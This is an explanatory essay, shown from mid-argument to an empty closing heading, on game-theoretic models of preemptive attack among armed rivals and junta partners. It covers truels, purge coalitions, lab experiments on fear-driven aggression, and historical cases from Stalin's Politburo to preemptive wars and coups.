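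The trap also requires the parties to reason many steps ahead. A commander who thinks only two or three steps ahead, and expects the same of the rival, would put the chance of attack at around a third in the first example, and the more reluctant half of the parties would not attack. The model is most useful for showing which changes are dangerous. For instance, a rumour that the rival's new leader might be a fanatic can raise the risk of attack far more than its probability suggests.

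### Why more weapons can reduce greed and increase fear

*Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) separates two reasons for attacking. The predatory motive is what a party gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and the preemptive motive is what it gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack. In the original game, the predatory motive is −1 and the preemptive motive is 2. If both parties know all the payoffs, peace is possible whenever the predatory motive is not positive, and more weapons always help keep the peace because they make war worse for the attacker.

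In a working-paper version of the article, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) then give each party its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. Each party attacks if its estimate falls below a cut-off. A party whose estimate is at the cut-off can't tell whether its rival's is a little higher or a little lower, so it puts the chance of being attacked at about one half. However small the errors in the estimates are, peace between equals therefore survives only if a party would not attack at those odds. In the original game, a one in three chance of being attacked is enough to make a party attack, so peace would not survive.

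More weapons can then make peace less secure, as in these invented figures, where peace is always worth 5:

| Weapons on both sides | Attack an unready rival | Both attack | Suffer a surprise attack | Chance of attack that justifies striking first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 64% |
| Middling | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Very destructive | −5 | −5.5 | −6 | 95% |

The more destructive weapons are, the less attractive it is to attack a peaceful rival. But moderately destructive weapons make fear a stronger motive to attack, because a surprise attack with them harms the victim much more than the attacker. With very destructive weapons, striking first gives little advantage.

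Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent direct fighting between the superpowers, while many observers blame semi-automatic weapons for fuelling African civil wars. The comparison is an interpretation of two well-known cases rather than a test, and the cases differ in many other ways.

A large difference in strength can also make both parties less likely to attack out of fear. If a strong party would get about 4.8 from a war and a weak one about 0.5, whoever started it, neither has much reason to preempt. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore doubt that outsiders should always try to equalise rival groups. The weak party must still be able to do enough damage to keep the strong party's payoff from war below 5, or the strong party will attack out of greed.

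A promise of outside intervention can help prevent war even if the intervention comes late. When everyone knows the payoffs, a promise to send peacekeepers after the fighting starts makes war more likely, because it spares the attacker a long conflict. When each side fears the other's intentions, the promise can also weaken the case for striking first, because it limits what a victim can lose. Suppose late intervention raises the value of attacking an unready rival from 4 to 4.2, of mutual attack from 2 to 2.6, and of suffering a surprise attack from 0 to 1.9. Striking first is then worthwhile only if the chance of being attacked is above 53 percent, up from 33 percent without intervention. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that such promises work best when a victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse during the war.

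### What can stop the cascade

A party can show that it is peaceful by giving up its ability to attack. In a version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, based on work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, each party first decides whether to mobilise. Each then sees whether the other has mobilised, and only a party that has mobilised can attack. In the ten-step example, the most reluctant 74 percent of parties would not mobilise, and the chance of war would fall from 100 percent to about 25 percent.

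Parties that don't mobilise take a serious risk, because one rival in eight is a committed attacker and will attack them while they are defenceless. Not mobilising fails as a signal of peaceful intent if such rivals are too common or the losses from a surprise attack are too great. It also fails between two fairly nervous security-seekers, who both mobilise as a precaution, see each other's preparations, and attack. Even the most peaceful party gains nothing by holding back if its rival can't see that it has done so, or if the party could still mobilise overnight.

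Talk can help even when lying carries no penalty. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each party sends either a friendly or a tough message before choosing whether to attack. The most reluctant parties send friendly messages and do not attack if they receive one. Committed attackers also send friendly messages but then attack. Moderately nervous parties prefer to send tough messages, because the replies help them match the rival's action.

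This sorting stops the cascade, because the most nervous security-seekers identify themselves and no longer frighten the others. Talk fails when committed attackers are common, because a friendly message then gives little reassurance, or when all the security-seekers are nearly ready to attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found in *Preventive Wars* that communication made preventive wars less likely in a laboratory bargaining game, so talk may also help when one side fears a rival's future strength.

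Inspection can reassure each side about things that inspectors can see, but Schelling pointed out that they can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure that an attack is real. An agreement to be less trigger-happy depends on that wait, so if one side breaks the agreement, the other may not find out until war begins. Two governments could agree to have no warning systems, which would be easier to check, but this is unsafe if either would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace.

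Schelling preferred measures that visibly reduce a party's ability to surprise its rival or improve the rival's warning system. He compared the parties to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. A rich government might likewise pay for its enemy's radar. But some improvements to warning systems would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

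Slower weapons reduce the reward for a surprise attack. If the rival always has time to respond, attacking it is worth only 2, the same as a war that both start. A party in the original game would then attack only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 60 percent, instead of 33 percent. But weapons that take days to prepare may be easy to destroy during those days, so slowing them helps most when they are also hard to destroy. If a surprise attack by the rival left a party with -2 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 43 percent.

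### When the victim cannot tell who struck

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim blames the right party. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable evidence about what happened. The defender wants to punish the guilty party but is worse off if it punishes an innocent one. It may detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong party.

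All three errors have happened. During the Stuxnet cyberattack on its nuclear facility at Natanz, Iran blamed the damage on faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. In 1998 the United States at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attack to the FBI, but it was a simulation by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party.

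In this model, one party's aggression encourages the others. Suppose that A and B are each 10 percent likely to attack, the evidence fits both equally well, and the defender retaliates only against a party it thinks is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. If A's chance of attacking rises to 30 percent, the defender will think B is only about 25 percent likely to be guilty, and B can attack without fear of retaliation. If B then attacks more often, the defender will also become less sure of A's guilt. A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy may therefore encourage everyone else to attack.

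Some attackers deliberately make their attacks look like someone else's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to imitate parties that are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose the defender is 60 percent sure of A's guilt after every attack and always retaliates against A. A new test then makes the defender 80 percent sure in half of the cases and only 40 percent sure in the rest. The defender now retaliates only in the first half, so A escapes punishment for a third of the attacks it made. The test protects A when it is innocent, but it also makes attacking safer for A. In the model, deterrence improves when the defender has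 fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without making their source harder to identify.

The defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance, but instead of promising to retaliate more after every attack, it may do better to promise less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Baliga and colleagues also recommend being tougher on the parties that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A promise to hold back in ambiguous cases is hard to keep in a power-sharing government, because a commander who has just lost a headquarters will be under pressure to punish somebody.

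### Laboratory tests of fear

People attack out of fear even when they have nothing to gain. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes an experiment in which two people each received 1,500 yen and a button they could press within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen to disable the other's button and make the other lose 1,000 yen, none of which went to the presser. If neither pressed, both kept everything. Almost half of the participants pressed. When only one of the two had a working button, one participant in 26 pressed it.

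*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) replicated the experiment with 176 students at Hokkaido University and lower stakes. Each student started with 1,000 yen, and the first to press the button paid 100 yen and reduced the other's payment by 500 yen. Overall, 19.3 percent of the students pressed it (30 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women).

Both experiments also tested hostility towards outsiders, using groups with no history of conflict. The replication sorted people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In the 2013 experiment, 32 percent attacked members of the other group and 29 percent attacked members of their own, not a significant difference. In the replication, the two rates were identical.

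The payoffs show whether attacking made financial sense. This table assumes that each person is equally likely to be faster if both press:

| Experiment | Loss from attacking a peaceful partner | Average gain from attacking a partner who also attacks | Chance of attack that justifies pressing | Share who pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013, both could attack | 100 yen | 450 yen | 18% | almost half |
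| 2013, only one could attack | 100 yen | none | never | 1 in 26 |
| 2017, both could attack | 100 yen | 200 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2013 experiment, fearful participants were right to press, because so many others did. In the replication, which used the same threshold as the commanders' game, those who pressed lost money on average. If they had seen a study showing how few people attacked, they might have held back.

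In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. Either player could disable the other, which wiped out the victim's earnings, sharply reduced their future income and ended their ability to strike back. The attacker gained no money. Abbink and de Haan found that players did not attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would, and in some conditions this fear led as many as 80 percent of participants to strike. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

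Later experiments give more mixed results about what increases or reduces fear. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) found that players in the laboratory arms race that favoured the better-armed player attacked much less often when they could not see how many weapons the other had, which left each unsure who was stronger. This suggests that inspection, which can reassure a frightened party, can also show a strong one that it is safe to attack. Players also attacked less when they could trade with each other. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, a study of group conflict, Song (2023) found that a potential threat made people afraid but did not change how often they attacked in a simple version of the game. Attacks became more common in versions with leaders or punishments.

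These experiments are good evidence that fear alone can cause attacks, because attackers could not gain money and few people attacked when they had nothing to fear. They are much weaker evidence that fear matters more than greed in real conflicts, because they offered no prize like the one McBride and Skaperdas's players fought over. An armed faction in a real government usually has both motives, and reassurance can remove only the fear.

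## How three or more armed partners change the result

A party that eliminates its only armed partner has nobody left to fear. If there is a third partner, it may shoot at the attacker, join the attack, or wait while the other two fight. Some groups of three can therefore keep a deal that any two of the partners would break, while in others the third partner's presence gives somebody a reason to attack.

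### Three perfect shots

The simplest model of this situation is the truel, a duel among three players. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charles never miss, take turns to fire and have unlimited ammunition. If Alice shoots Bob, Charles will shoot her next, because she is his only remaining threat. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, explain that nobody wants to be the first to eliminate an opponent, so all three survive.

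Less accurate partners can hold fire for the same reason. Suppose that three partners each hold a third of the prize and hit with probability *p*. If one of them eliminates another, the last two fight to the finish and the bystander shoots first. After a successful shot, the attacker can expect

(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*)

of the prize. With *p* = 0.8 this is one sixth, half of what the attacker had before. With *p* = 0.3 it is about 41 percent, so attacking pays if a miss goes unpunished. The break-even point is *p* = 0.5. When two partners shoot in turn, no deal survives if both are more accurate than that. When there are three, the same accuracy protects the deal.

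### Missing on purpose

Now suppose Alice hits one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Charles always. They fire in that order until one is left, and only the last survivor gets anything. Bob and Charles will shoot at each other, since each would rather face Alice in the final duel. Alice can shoot at either of them or fire into the air.

If she fires into the air, Bob shoots at Charles. Two times in three he hits, and Alice then has the first shot in a duel with Bob, which she wins with probability (1/3)/(1 − 2/3 × 1/3) = 3/7. One time in three Bob misses and Charles kills him. Alice then has a single shot at Charles, which succeeds one time in three. Her total chance of survival is

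2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent.

If Alice shoots at Charles and hits him, Bob gets the first shot in the duel, and her chance falls to 1/7. If she hits Bob, Charles kills her. When she misses, she is in the same position as if she had fired into the air. The survival chances are therefore:

| Alice's first shot | Alice | Bob | Charles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Into the air | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
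| At Charles | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| At Bob | 26.5% | 25.4% | 48.1% |

Alice, the weakest shot, does best by missing on purpose, and the player who never misses then has the lowest chance of surviving. In *Truels and strategies for survival*, Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) simulated this kind of truel, or three-way duel, a million times for each combination of accuracies, with the strongest player always hitting. Missing on purpose greatly widened the range of accuracies in which the weakest player was the most likely to survive.

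These players gain nothing from surviving together, so they have no peace to keep. If each instead started with a third of the prize, the deal would fail. Bob could expect about 38 percent from shooting at Charles, which is more than his share. Alice would have no reason to stop him, since she could expect about 40 percent from the fight.

### Order of fire and the last bullet

Charles, the perfect shot, is weak partly because he fires last. If he fires second, after Alice has fired into the air, he kills Bob at once. Alice then gets one shot at him, so his chance of survival rises from two ninths to two thirds. In a real government, the order of fire might depend on which commander has troops in the capital.

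The strongest player can be the least likely to survive even when the next shooter is drawn at random. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral give an example with three players whose accuracies are 100, 80 and 50 percent. Each aims at the strongest opponent, and their chances of survival are 29, 35 and 36 percent, respectively. With more than three players, the strongest is in even more danger because all the others aim at that player.

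*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an exception. If the two stronger players fire before the weakest, there is an additional equilibrium in which the strongest is the most likely to survive. The two stronger players hold fire, and the weakest must then shoot at one of them because the game ends with nobody receiving anything if all three hold fire in succession. Partners in a working government lose nothing by holding fire, so the weakest would not face that pressure.

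The number of bullets matters as much as the firing order. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a summary of work by Kilgour and Brams, considers three players who never miss and have one bullet each. The first player fires into the air and is then no threat to anyone. One of the other two then shoots the other, which leaves two survivors.

Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, prove that somebody always shoots when players who never miss all know how many rounds there will be. The last player to fire need not fear retaliation, and the others anticipate that shot. Over several rounds, exactly one player survives if they fire in turn, and none survive if they fire simultaneously.

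An interim government that must dissolve on a fixed date may have this problem if one commander can act just before the deadline. An enforceable agreement could help. Bossert and colleagues find that, in the simultaneous game, all three players would accept a binding promise of restraint and no group could do better by rejecting it.

Likes and dislikes can also affect who survives. In the same model, each player would rather see one opponent dead than the other. When the players fire in turn for several rounds, a player who is nobody's preferred target is the sole survivor. A faction acceptable to both rivals may therefore be safer than one would expect from its weapons.

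### Purges and the partners who refuse to join them

Truels leave out the most obvious danger in a junta, that two members join forces against the third. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) model this danger. Each member has a known strength, and a group stronger than its opponents removes them with certainty. Members cannot bind themselves to leave one another alone afterwards, so a member joins a purge only if it expects to survive the next one.

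Suppose that the strengths are 4, 3 and 2, and that the members share income in the same proportions. Any two can remove the third:

| Members of the pact | Target | What happens next | Who refuses to join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 3 | 2 | 4 removes 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | 4 removes 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 4 | 3 removes 2 | 2 |

In each possible alliance against another partner, the weaker ally would be helping to bring about its own removal. The partners therefore distrust each other too much to form an alliance, and none can win alone, so the junta lasts with all its members.

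A junta whose members have strengths of 4, 3 and 3 is unstable because the two weaker members can remove the strongest, and neither can then overpower the other. Each one's share of the income rises from 30 to 50 percent. In this case, making two partners equal to reassure them gives them the trust they need to attack the third.

Larger juntas can also be stable. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, give the example of four members with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members have a combined strength of 21, just enough to overpower the strongest. If any of them were removed, the strongest could overpower the rest, so none of them will help it remove another. The 7 and the 3 also refuse to join the 11 in removing the strongest, because the 11 would then be stronger than the two of them combined and would remove them both.

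Small changes in strength can destroy this balance. If the weakest member grows from 3 to 5, the three smaller members can remove the strongest and then live safely together, because the largest of them, at 11, is weaker than the other two combined (7 + 5). All three gain, so they attack. If the weakest member instead shrinks from 3 to 1, the member with strength 20 is stronger than the other three combined and removes them. An outsider who arms or disarms the weakest faction may therefore bring down the arrangement.

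### When the stronger side can lose

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn keep the rest of the structure but make the result of each fight uncertain. An attacking side with strength *A* beats a defending side with strength *D* with probability

*A*^α / (*A*^α + *D*^α).

The exponent α measures how much strength affects who wins a fight. When α is 0, every fight is a coin toss. When it is 1, the chance of winning is proportional to strength, and when it is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. When α is above 1, allies have a better chance of winning together than the sum of their chances fighting separately. In peacetime, members receive income in proportion to their strength.

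In the model, two survivors almost always fight. Suppose one has 0.6 of the power and the other 0.4, with α = 2. The stronger wins with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69 percent. This is more than its 60 percent share, so it attacks. If α is below 1, the weaker survivor's chance of winning exceeds its share, so it attacks instead. If α is exactly 1, each side's chance equals its share, and neither gains by attacking. The model leaves out damage from war, which could deter both survivors from fighting.

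Partners may still form a pact when they know that they will fight each other afterwards. If three partners are equal and α = 2, two of them together beat the third with probability 4/5, and each then has an even chance against the other. Each ally can therefore expect a 40 percent share, compared with the one-third share it has now. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, a weaker partner in a pact is certain to lose the next fight, but here it has some chance of winning, so it is willing to join more purges.

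A member can also attack another alone, and the bystander then chooses whether to help one side or wait to face the winner. Polborn and Polborn show that the bystander either helps the weaker side or stays out. It never helps the stronger side, because it would risk dying in the first fight to make its most dangerous opponent more likely to win.

Either choice can cause trouble. The junta with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, which was safe when the stronger side always won, fails here for two different reasons:

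| α | Who attacks | What the 2 does | Attacker's chance of final victory | Attacker's peaceful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 attacks 3 | Stays out | 51% | 44% |
| 5 | 3 attacks 4 | Joins the 3 | 67% | 33% |

When α = 2, the weakest member has a 24 percent chance of final victory if it stays out and a 19 percent chance if it helps the 3. It therefore stays out, and the strongest can take on its rivals one at a time.

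When α = 5, the weakest member would refuse a pact with the 3, because its peaceful share is 22 percent and joining the 3 gives it only a 9 percent chance of final victory. But once the 3 has attacked the 4, peace is no longer available. If the weakest member stays out, it has only a 5 percent chance, because it will probably have to face the 4 alone. It therefore joins, and the 3 attacks because it foresees this.

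Polborn and Polborn suggest that the First World War can be read in a similar way. On this reading, Serbia and Austria started fighting to draw in Russia and Germany, which were not particularly keen to start a war but would join one already under way.

### How rare stable trios are

Polborn and Polborn count a trio as stable if no member can do better than permanent peace by attacking alone or forming a pact. They find no stable trios when α is below 1 and practically none when it is above 20. Between those values, only a very small set of power divisions is stable. In most of them, the two weaker members together are barely stronger than the strongest. The two weaker members must also be almost equal in power if α is close to 1, but quite unequal if it is around 3. No division that is stable when α is 1.2 is stable when it is 3.

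For example, shares of 49, 27 and 24 percent are stable when α = 1.2. The strongest member could expect only 47 percent from attacking its rivals one after the other. The middle member would like a pact with the weakest, but the weakest would refuse because it could expect only 23.8 percent from the pact and already has 24. With a difference of only 0.2 percentage points, the deal would not survive much error in anyone's estimates.

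Even this set of stable trios seems too large. Polborn and Polborn classify shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent as stable when α = 2.2, but by their own formula the strongest member gains by attacking the middle one. The weakest stays out because its chance of final victory is 3.5 percent if it waits and 2.3 percent if it helps the middle member. The strongest has a 62 percent chance of beating the middle member and, if it does, a 97 percent chance of then beating the weakest. Its overall chance of victory is therefore about 60 percent, well above its 50 percent share.

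The stability test is also lenient in another way, because it assumes that a member who doesn't attack will be left in peace. Polborn and Polborn prove that if each member instead gets at least one chance to start a fight, in any order, no more trios become stable and some become unstable, since a member who expects an attack may accept a pact it would otherwise refuse.

The damage a war would cause can make an attack on a third member more attractive, because it keeps the two survivors at peace. Suppose that, in the junta with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker members would do each other too much damage to risk a fight. The weakest member, with no need to fear the second strongest, can then join it in removing the strongest and raise its own share from 22 to 40 percent. Secure retaliation between two members could have the same effect, so measures that would stabilise a pair can endanger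 anyone outside it.

### Taking resources instead of removing rivals

A winning coalition may prefer to take and divide a rival's resources. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 2010) describes a game among states whose only explicit rule is that any player can overcome a weaker one. In a related model by Niou and Ordeshook (1990), coalitions can take some or all of a victim's resources and decide how to share them. According to Polborn and Polborn, that model is stable only if one actor controls exactly half of the resources.

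An example with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent shows why. The two smaller actors together can match the largest but not defeat it. If the largest gained anything, it would have more than half and could take the rest, so neither of the others will help it. The largest has no reason to help one of the others gain at the third's expense.

When three partners hold shares in the ratio 4:3:2, none has half the total. The two weaker partners can defeat the strongest and divide its resources so that each ends up with 4.5 and neither can overcome the other. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the weakest partner refuses this attack because its ally would still be stronger afterwards. When the victim's resources can be divided, the ally can remove that objection by handing over enough of them to make the two equal. To judge a real trio, it therefore helps to know whether the victim's power can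 be transferred. Oil revenue and ammunition can be, but a region's loyalty often can't.

A model by Jordan (2006) also lets coalitions redistribute resources without removing the victim. In both models, the stronger coalition always wins and everyone is on one side or the other, so neither model can produce a war in which a bystander waits for the winner.

These models also hold strength constant until somebody attacks. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) studies any number of countries that can bargain while their military strength changes partly at random. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them, which resembles Wiseman's result for firms that can bankrupt one another. If they are less patient, peace is easier to sustain when they are equally strong or when something preserves existing inequalities.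 Adding more countries has no consistent effect.

Equality therefore helps keep the peace in Krainin and Wiseman's model but undermines it in Polborn and Polborn's, where two of three near-equals always have a reason to unite against the third. Polborn and Polborn's model deals with pacts among members who cannot pay one another to keep the peace and whose relative power stays fixed while it lasts. Krainin and Wiseman's deals with continuing shifts in power among countries that can bargain. Equalising three factions makes most sense when the main worry is a future shift in power and there is a separate safeguard against pacts.

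### Moscow after Lenin and Rome after Caesar

When Lenin died in 1924, seven members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, shared the leadership of the Soviet Union. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, whom many saw as Lenin's heir. With support from Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, he then expelled Kamenev and Zinoviev from the party leadership while Trotsky stood aside. Stalin expelled Trotsky next, and in 1929 and 1930 he removed his three remaining allies from the Politburo. Over the next decade or so, five of his six rivals died on his orders and the other killed himself.

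Polborn and Polborn use the Politburo purges as a motivating example, and their model fits the sequence of events better than Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's earlier model does. In the earlier model, nobody joins a purge that will lead to their own, and power reaches its final distribution in one step. But Kamenev and Zinoviev joined one purge and fell in the next. Polborn and Polborn's model allows for this and for Trotsky's decision to wait, although they analyse a group of three and the Politburo had seven members.

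Kamenev and Zinoviev may not have known they were taking a gamble. Few observers in 1924 thought Stalin was the strongest member, and his allies may have expected to dispose of him later. If so, they misjudged who was stronger, and Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model could explain the first purge as well.

The Second Triumvirate in Rome is a closer match because it had three members. Mark Antony and Octavian were about equally powerful, and Lepidus was much weaker. After several years of peace, Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC and Antony did not intervene. Octavian later fought Antony and won.

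An example with invented shares shows why Antony's choice to stay out could have been reasonable. Suppose that Octavian had 46 percent of the power, Antony 44 and Lepidus 10, with α = 1.5. If Octavian attacks Lepidus first, both strong partners gain at Lepidus's expense. Octavian's chance of final victory rises to about 47 percent, while Antony's is 52 percent if he stays out and 51 percent if he helps Lepidus.

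A three-way duel (a "truel") among good shots fits the Roman case poorly, because Octavian didn't expose himself to an easy shot from Antony by attacking Lepidus. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model doesn't easily explain how the triumvirate ended. If Antony and Octavian were equal, neither could have been sure of removing the other, and their alliance should have lasted. If one was clearly stronger, the weaker one should have protected Lepidus.

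### What the bystander does next

A bystander who can join a fight late may protect one partner and endanger another. In the junta whose partners have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, with α = 5, the weakest partner will help the middle one whichever side starts the war. The strongest would therefore have only a 25 percent chance of winning if it attacked, so it keeps the peace. The middle partner would have a 67 percent chance, so it attacks.

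The deal would be much safer if the 2 could promise to defend whoever came under attack, because the 3 would then almost certainly lose a war against the 4. But if the 3 did attack, the 2 would have about a 3 percent chance of final victory by keeping its promise and a 9 percent chance by joining the attacker, so the 3 has no reason to believe the promise. The political scientist George Quester, quoted in Niou and colleagues, describes the classic balance of power as a system in which uninvolved states help whichever side is losing. That rule restrains a dominant state, but it offers little protection against a weaker state that starts a war in the hope of finding allies.

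Whether an actor gains by attacking depends just as much on how much strength it has left after winning. Polborn and Polborn assume that the winner of a fight keeps its full strength, although they note that casualties could reduce it and captured resources could increase it. Suppose instead that winning costs the victor half its strength. When α = 2, the actor with strength 4 still has a 64 percent chance of beating the actor with strength 3, but it then meets the actor with strength 2 on equal terms. Its chance of final victory falls from 51 to 32 percent, which is less than its peaceful share, so it no longer attacks.

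A commander who must send his best brigades across the capital to seize a rival leaves his own headquarters open to the third commander, so he has more reason to hold back than one who can make the arrest with a dozen police officers. That reason disappears if he and the third commander carry out the purge together, because nobody is left to exploit their weakness. With three equal partners and α = 2, two would still form a pact against the third even if each lost half its strength in the first fight, because they would enter the final fight against each other equally weakened.

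## What wars, juntas and peace settlements show

In Brams and Kilgour's duel, somebody always shoots if attacking carries no penalty. Most real armed rivals, however, go years without attacking each other. Neighbouring states live alongside each other's armies, and most defence ministers never try to overthrow their president. The simplest model therefore overestimates how often attacks happen. The later models, which add damage, retaliation, shifts in power and fear, could still correctly predict when attacks happen.

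### Preemptive wars between states

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1815 and found three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War.

Betts (2003) argues in *Striking First* that only Israel was clearly right to attack. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and Israel's borders left it little room to absorb an offensive. Israel also could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without risking economic collapse, so waiting would have weakened it even without an immediate attack. In Korea, Chinese leaders feared that American troops would move against China after reaching the Yalu River. Betts considers it almost certain that they would not have, so China seems to have intervened out of fear for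 its security after misjudging American intentions.

Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) counts preemptive and preventive wars together and finds many more. It uses standard databases covering 79 wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. These databases distinguish "revisionist" states, which want to change the existing order, from "status quo" states, which do not. Lindley classes a war as preemptive or preventive if a status quo state attacked a revisionist one, because a satisfied state presumably attacks only out of fear of the future. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules.

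Most of the gap between three wars and 23 comes from these definitions. Reiter counted only wars in which the attacker feared an imminent attack. Lindley's databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate preemption from prevention. His rule can also miss preventive wars, since a state that wants territory and fears decline may count as revisionist. Betts thinks preventive wars are common if judged by the attackers' own reasons, because most governments that attack without immediate provocation believe they are preventing something worse. So the count depends heavily on whose account of the motive a researcher accepts.

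Lindley also compared the two sides' strength, using an index of population, industry and military resources. States that started preemptive or preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of their victims. This fits the models in which a party fights because it expects its position to get worse. It fits poorly with the idea that the side with the best chance of success poses the greatest danger.

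### What their rarity proves

Preemptive wars may be rare because first-strike advantages are usually too small to outweigh the losses from war. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, gives this explanation, which agrees with Fearon's view that such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range than eliminate it. Governments may also have spotted the most dangerous situations and corrected them, for example by dispersing their aircraft or hiding their missiles. If so, it would be a mistake to stop taking the danger seriously.

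Fear of blame is another reason to wait. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) cites Israel's decision in October 1973 not to preempt an Egyptian attack. Striking first would have offered a considerable military advantage, but the political losses abroad would have outweighed it. The duel leaves out allies who might withdraw their support from whoever shoots first. A faction that depends on foreign money or weapons has a similar reason to let its partner strike first, if it can survive the attack.

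A count of wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Lindley's sources list about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, and 79 major wars, so only about 3 percent of disputes became wars of that size. Reiter's count cannot be used to measure how dangerous a first-strike advantage is, because that would require comparing disputes in which one existed with disputes in which it did not.

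Having few cases is an especially serious problem for judging the risk in nuclear crises. Suppose there had been 20 serious confrontations between nuclear powers and none had ended in a first strike. Even if the chance of a first strike had been 14 percent each time, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. A rare kind of war can also do enormous harm, as the First World War, one of Reiter's three cases, did.

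### Who removes dictators

Attacks are much more common inside governments. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik listed every dictator who held office for at least a day and lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The list excludes those who died naturally or left through elections, votes by a ruling body or hereditary succession. Svolik could establish how 303 of the listed dictators were removed. Insiders ousted 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

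Svolik calls any forced removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. Other researchers define coups more narrowly. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the executive, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extends Svolik's data to 2012 but counts only military seizures of power, as a share of all exits. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also includes conspiracies that never led to an attempt.

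| Source | Period | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Svolik | 1946–2008 | Insiders caused 68% of nonconstitutional exits |
| Kendall-Taylor and Frantz | 1960s and 1970s | Military coups caused about half of all exits |
| Kendall-Taylor and Frantz | Decade to 2012 | Military coups caused less than 10% of all exits |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, 281 conspiracies |

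Soldiers run fewer governments than they used to, so the fall in the coup share does not mean that armed partners have learned to trust each other. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) reports that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 percent afterwards. Coups have also returned in one region, Africa, where *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov 2026) counts eleven between 2020 and 2025.

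These figures all exclude leaders' attacks on their partners. Stalin's removal of his allies would not be among Svolik's 205 cases, because Stalin kept his own post. Svolik describes how a leader can gain power in small steps, each too uncertain in its outcome to provoke a rebellion, until his allies can no longer threaten him. Such leaders tend to last a long time and to fall for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost power to a foreign army and Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising. A long peace among a regime's leaders may therefore mean that one of them already dominates the others.

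Regular meetings with formal rules can slow this process. Svolik argues that bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee let allies see whether the leader is keeping the bargain. They also prevent some rebellions that would have started from a misunderstanding. Inspection offers two frightened states the same benefit. These bodies can provide it without a court that could overrule the leader.

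### Why juntas are short-lived

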